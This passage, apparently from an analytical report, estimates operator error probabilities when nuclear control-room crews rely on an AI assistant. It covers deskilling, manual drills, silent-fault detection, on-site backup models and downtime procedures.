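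The result depends as much on the crew's unaided HEP of 0.08 as on the assistant's availability, and nobody has measured the 0.08. It assumes that long reliance doubles the crew's own error probability. The second fractions experiment suggests a ratio of about 1.3 after ten minutes, and the Polish study (with the invented 40%) suggests about 1.5 after three months. With a ratio of 1.5, the crew's unaided HEP is 0.06, and the overall HEP for the accident with 80% availability is 0.028. SPAR-H can't be used to estimate the ratio, because its training factor counts months of experience whether or not the crew had an assistant during them.

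### Drills and other remedies

The obvious remedy is regular practice without the assistant. Stein recommends periodic manual exercises for nuclear safety reviewers, who face a slower version of the same problem. He also reports that pilots who train with deliberate automation failures still sometimes rely on automation uncritically, but less than pilots who are only warned about doing so.

None of the withdrawal studies above was designed to test drills, but the Polish study did so by accident. After the software arrived, the centres switched it on or off according to the date, so the doctors did nearly half their examinations without it. If the fall in detection was a real loss of skill, that much unassisted work didn't prevent it. One possible reason is that a doctor who misses an adenoma usually never finds out. Bainbridge thought operators needed to see the results of their decisions,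 which a simulator instructor can show them at the end of a session.

Testing whether drills help by counting failures would be slow. Detecting a drop in the unassisted human error probability (HEP) from 0.08 to 0.04 would take about 560 crews in each group, according to the sample-size rule used for the clinical trials. Researchers could use far fewer crews if they chose harder scenarios or measured the time to a correct diagnosis.

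Changing how the assistant helps has been tested more, though only with students. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 scored 17% lower on later exams taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers reduced the harm, but later papers disagree about how much. *The enrichment paradox* says it eliminated the decline, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* says it largely mitigated the harm, and Liu and colleagues say it partially mitigated it. An assistant that withholds the answer might suit training, but it would be a poor choice during a tube rupture, when the crew needs the diagnosis quickly.

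Engineers can do more about silent faults. The software could refuse to answer when the document search returns nothing, and show the time of every sensor reading it uses. It could also ask the assistant a test question every minute, such as the revision number of the isolation procedure, which only the plant's documents contain. A wrong reply would switch the display to "unavailable" and turn the silent fault into a visible outage. That would bring the human error probability (HEP) in the table's third row back from 0.042 to 0.032.

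A plant could also run a smaller model on site with backup power. If its advice is worse, with an assisted human error probability (HEP) of 0.03, but it stays available in 98% of accidents, the total HEP is 0.031. That is about the same as with the better remote model in an accident that cuts the remote model's availability to 80%. The remote model is better on an average day, but when the plant has lost its network, the HEP with the local model is less than half as high.

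Operators still need a procedure for working without either kind of assistant. Hospitals already have downtime procedures for their electronic records, typically with paper forms and a read-only copy of recent charts, and control-room crews train for the loss of displays. These measures help staff work without information they normally have, but it is unclear whether any hospital or plant has a procedure for working without an assistant's advice. Such a procedure would have to specify how long to wait for a reply, who takes over the diagnosis, and which earlier answers to recheck if the assistant turns out to have been working without access to its documents.
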